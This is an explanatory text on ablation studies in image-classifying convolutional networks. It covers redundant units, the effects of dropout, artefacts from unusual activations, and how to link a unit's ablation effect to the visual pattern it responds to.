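*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels by how strongly they relate to the tail of a Birman cat in one photograph. The study then removed 70 per cent of the channels and measured the probability that the network gave to "Birman" on other photographs of the breed. The probability was 0.61 when the channels most related to the tail were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the least related were removed first. The tail-related channels therefore mattered more than others, but the network still usually favoured the right breed without them, so it must have had other evidence.

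### Redundant units and unusual activations

A network may use a unit even if removing it has no effect. Suppose two units each have an activation of 10 when a wheel is present and 0 otherwise, and a later unit signals "bicycle" when their sum exceeds 5. When a wheel is present, removing either unit leaves a sum of 10, so the later unit still signals "bicycle". Removing both reduces the sum to 0, and it no longer does. Someone who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them.

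Removing several units together can reveal this kind of redundancy. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given scene. Accuracy on that scene fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

The effect of removing a single unit also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the scene AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the last convolutional layer's channels at each training step. This spread the information about each scene over more units in that layer, so removing one of them after training did much less damage to the classification of any single scene. Fewer units also matched a labelled pattern, and removing units from the layer below did more damage.

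Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by creating combinations of activations that did not occur in training. When Bau and colleagues removed 492 of a layer's 512 units, the later layers received input from only the remaining 20. Some of the fall in overall accuracy to 2.1 per cent may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of useful information. Removing a single unit can cause a milder form of the problem. An activation of zero may be common for a snow unit, but it is unusual when the units for skis and mountains are strongly active.

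Comparing zero, mean and resample ablation helps to detect damage caused by an unusual replacement value. If all three worsen performance on the same classes, that explanation is less likely. A researcher can also remove random units with similar average activations to see how much damage comes from the disturbance alone.

### An effect on a class does not name the pattern

Ablation shows which classes depend on a unit, but it doesn't identify the pattern the unit responds to. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. ImageNet has no class for faces, and removing the face units did most harm to classes that included several dog breeds as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Removing the word units did most harm to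 insects and to objects such as padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. A reader would be unlikely to guess from this second list alone that the units responded to words.

A unit can be important without responding to any pattern that a person could name. As Morcos and colleagues removed more units, networks trained on randomly labelled images lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones. Because the labels were random, this loss cannot show that the units had detected a meaningful pattern.

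A unit may also respond to the absence of something from the image. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that 2,036 of the 2,048 channels it tested in a ResNet-50 encode the absence of some concept. Suppose a unit is active when a street has no people in it. Removing the unit might lower accuracy for "alley", and a researcher who looked only at that class might call the unit an alley detector.

To connect the effect of removing a unit with a particular pattern, a researcher can compare images within one class. For the wheel unit, these could be photographs of bicycles with visible wheels and others with the wheels hidden behind a wall. If the network uses the unit's response to wheels, removing the unit should lower the bicycle score mainly when the wheels are visible. An equal fall in both groups would suggest that the unit responds to something else, such as handlebars or a road.

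The researcher can also raise the unit from its lower mode to its upper mode in photographs without wheels. If the network uses the unit's output as evidence of wheels, the scores for bicycles and lorries should rise relative to those for boats and teapots. The size of the change also matters, because a rise of 0.1 in the bicycle score will rarely change the label when the leading class is 5 points ahead, even if the rise appears in every photograph.
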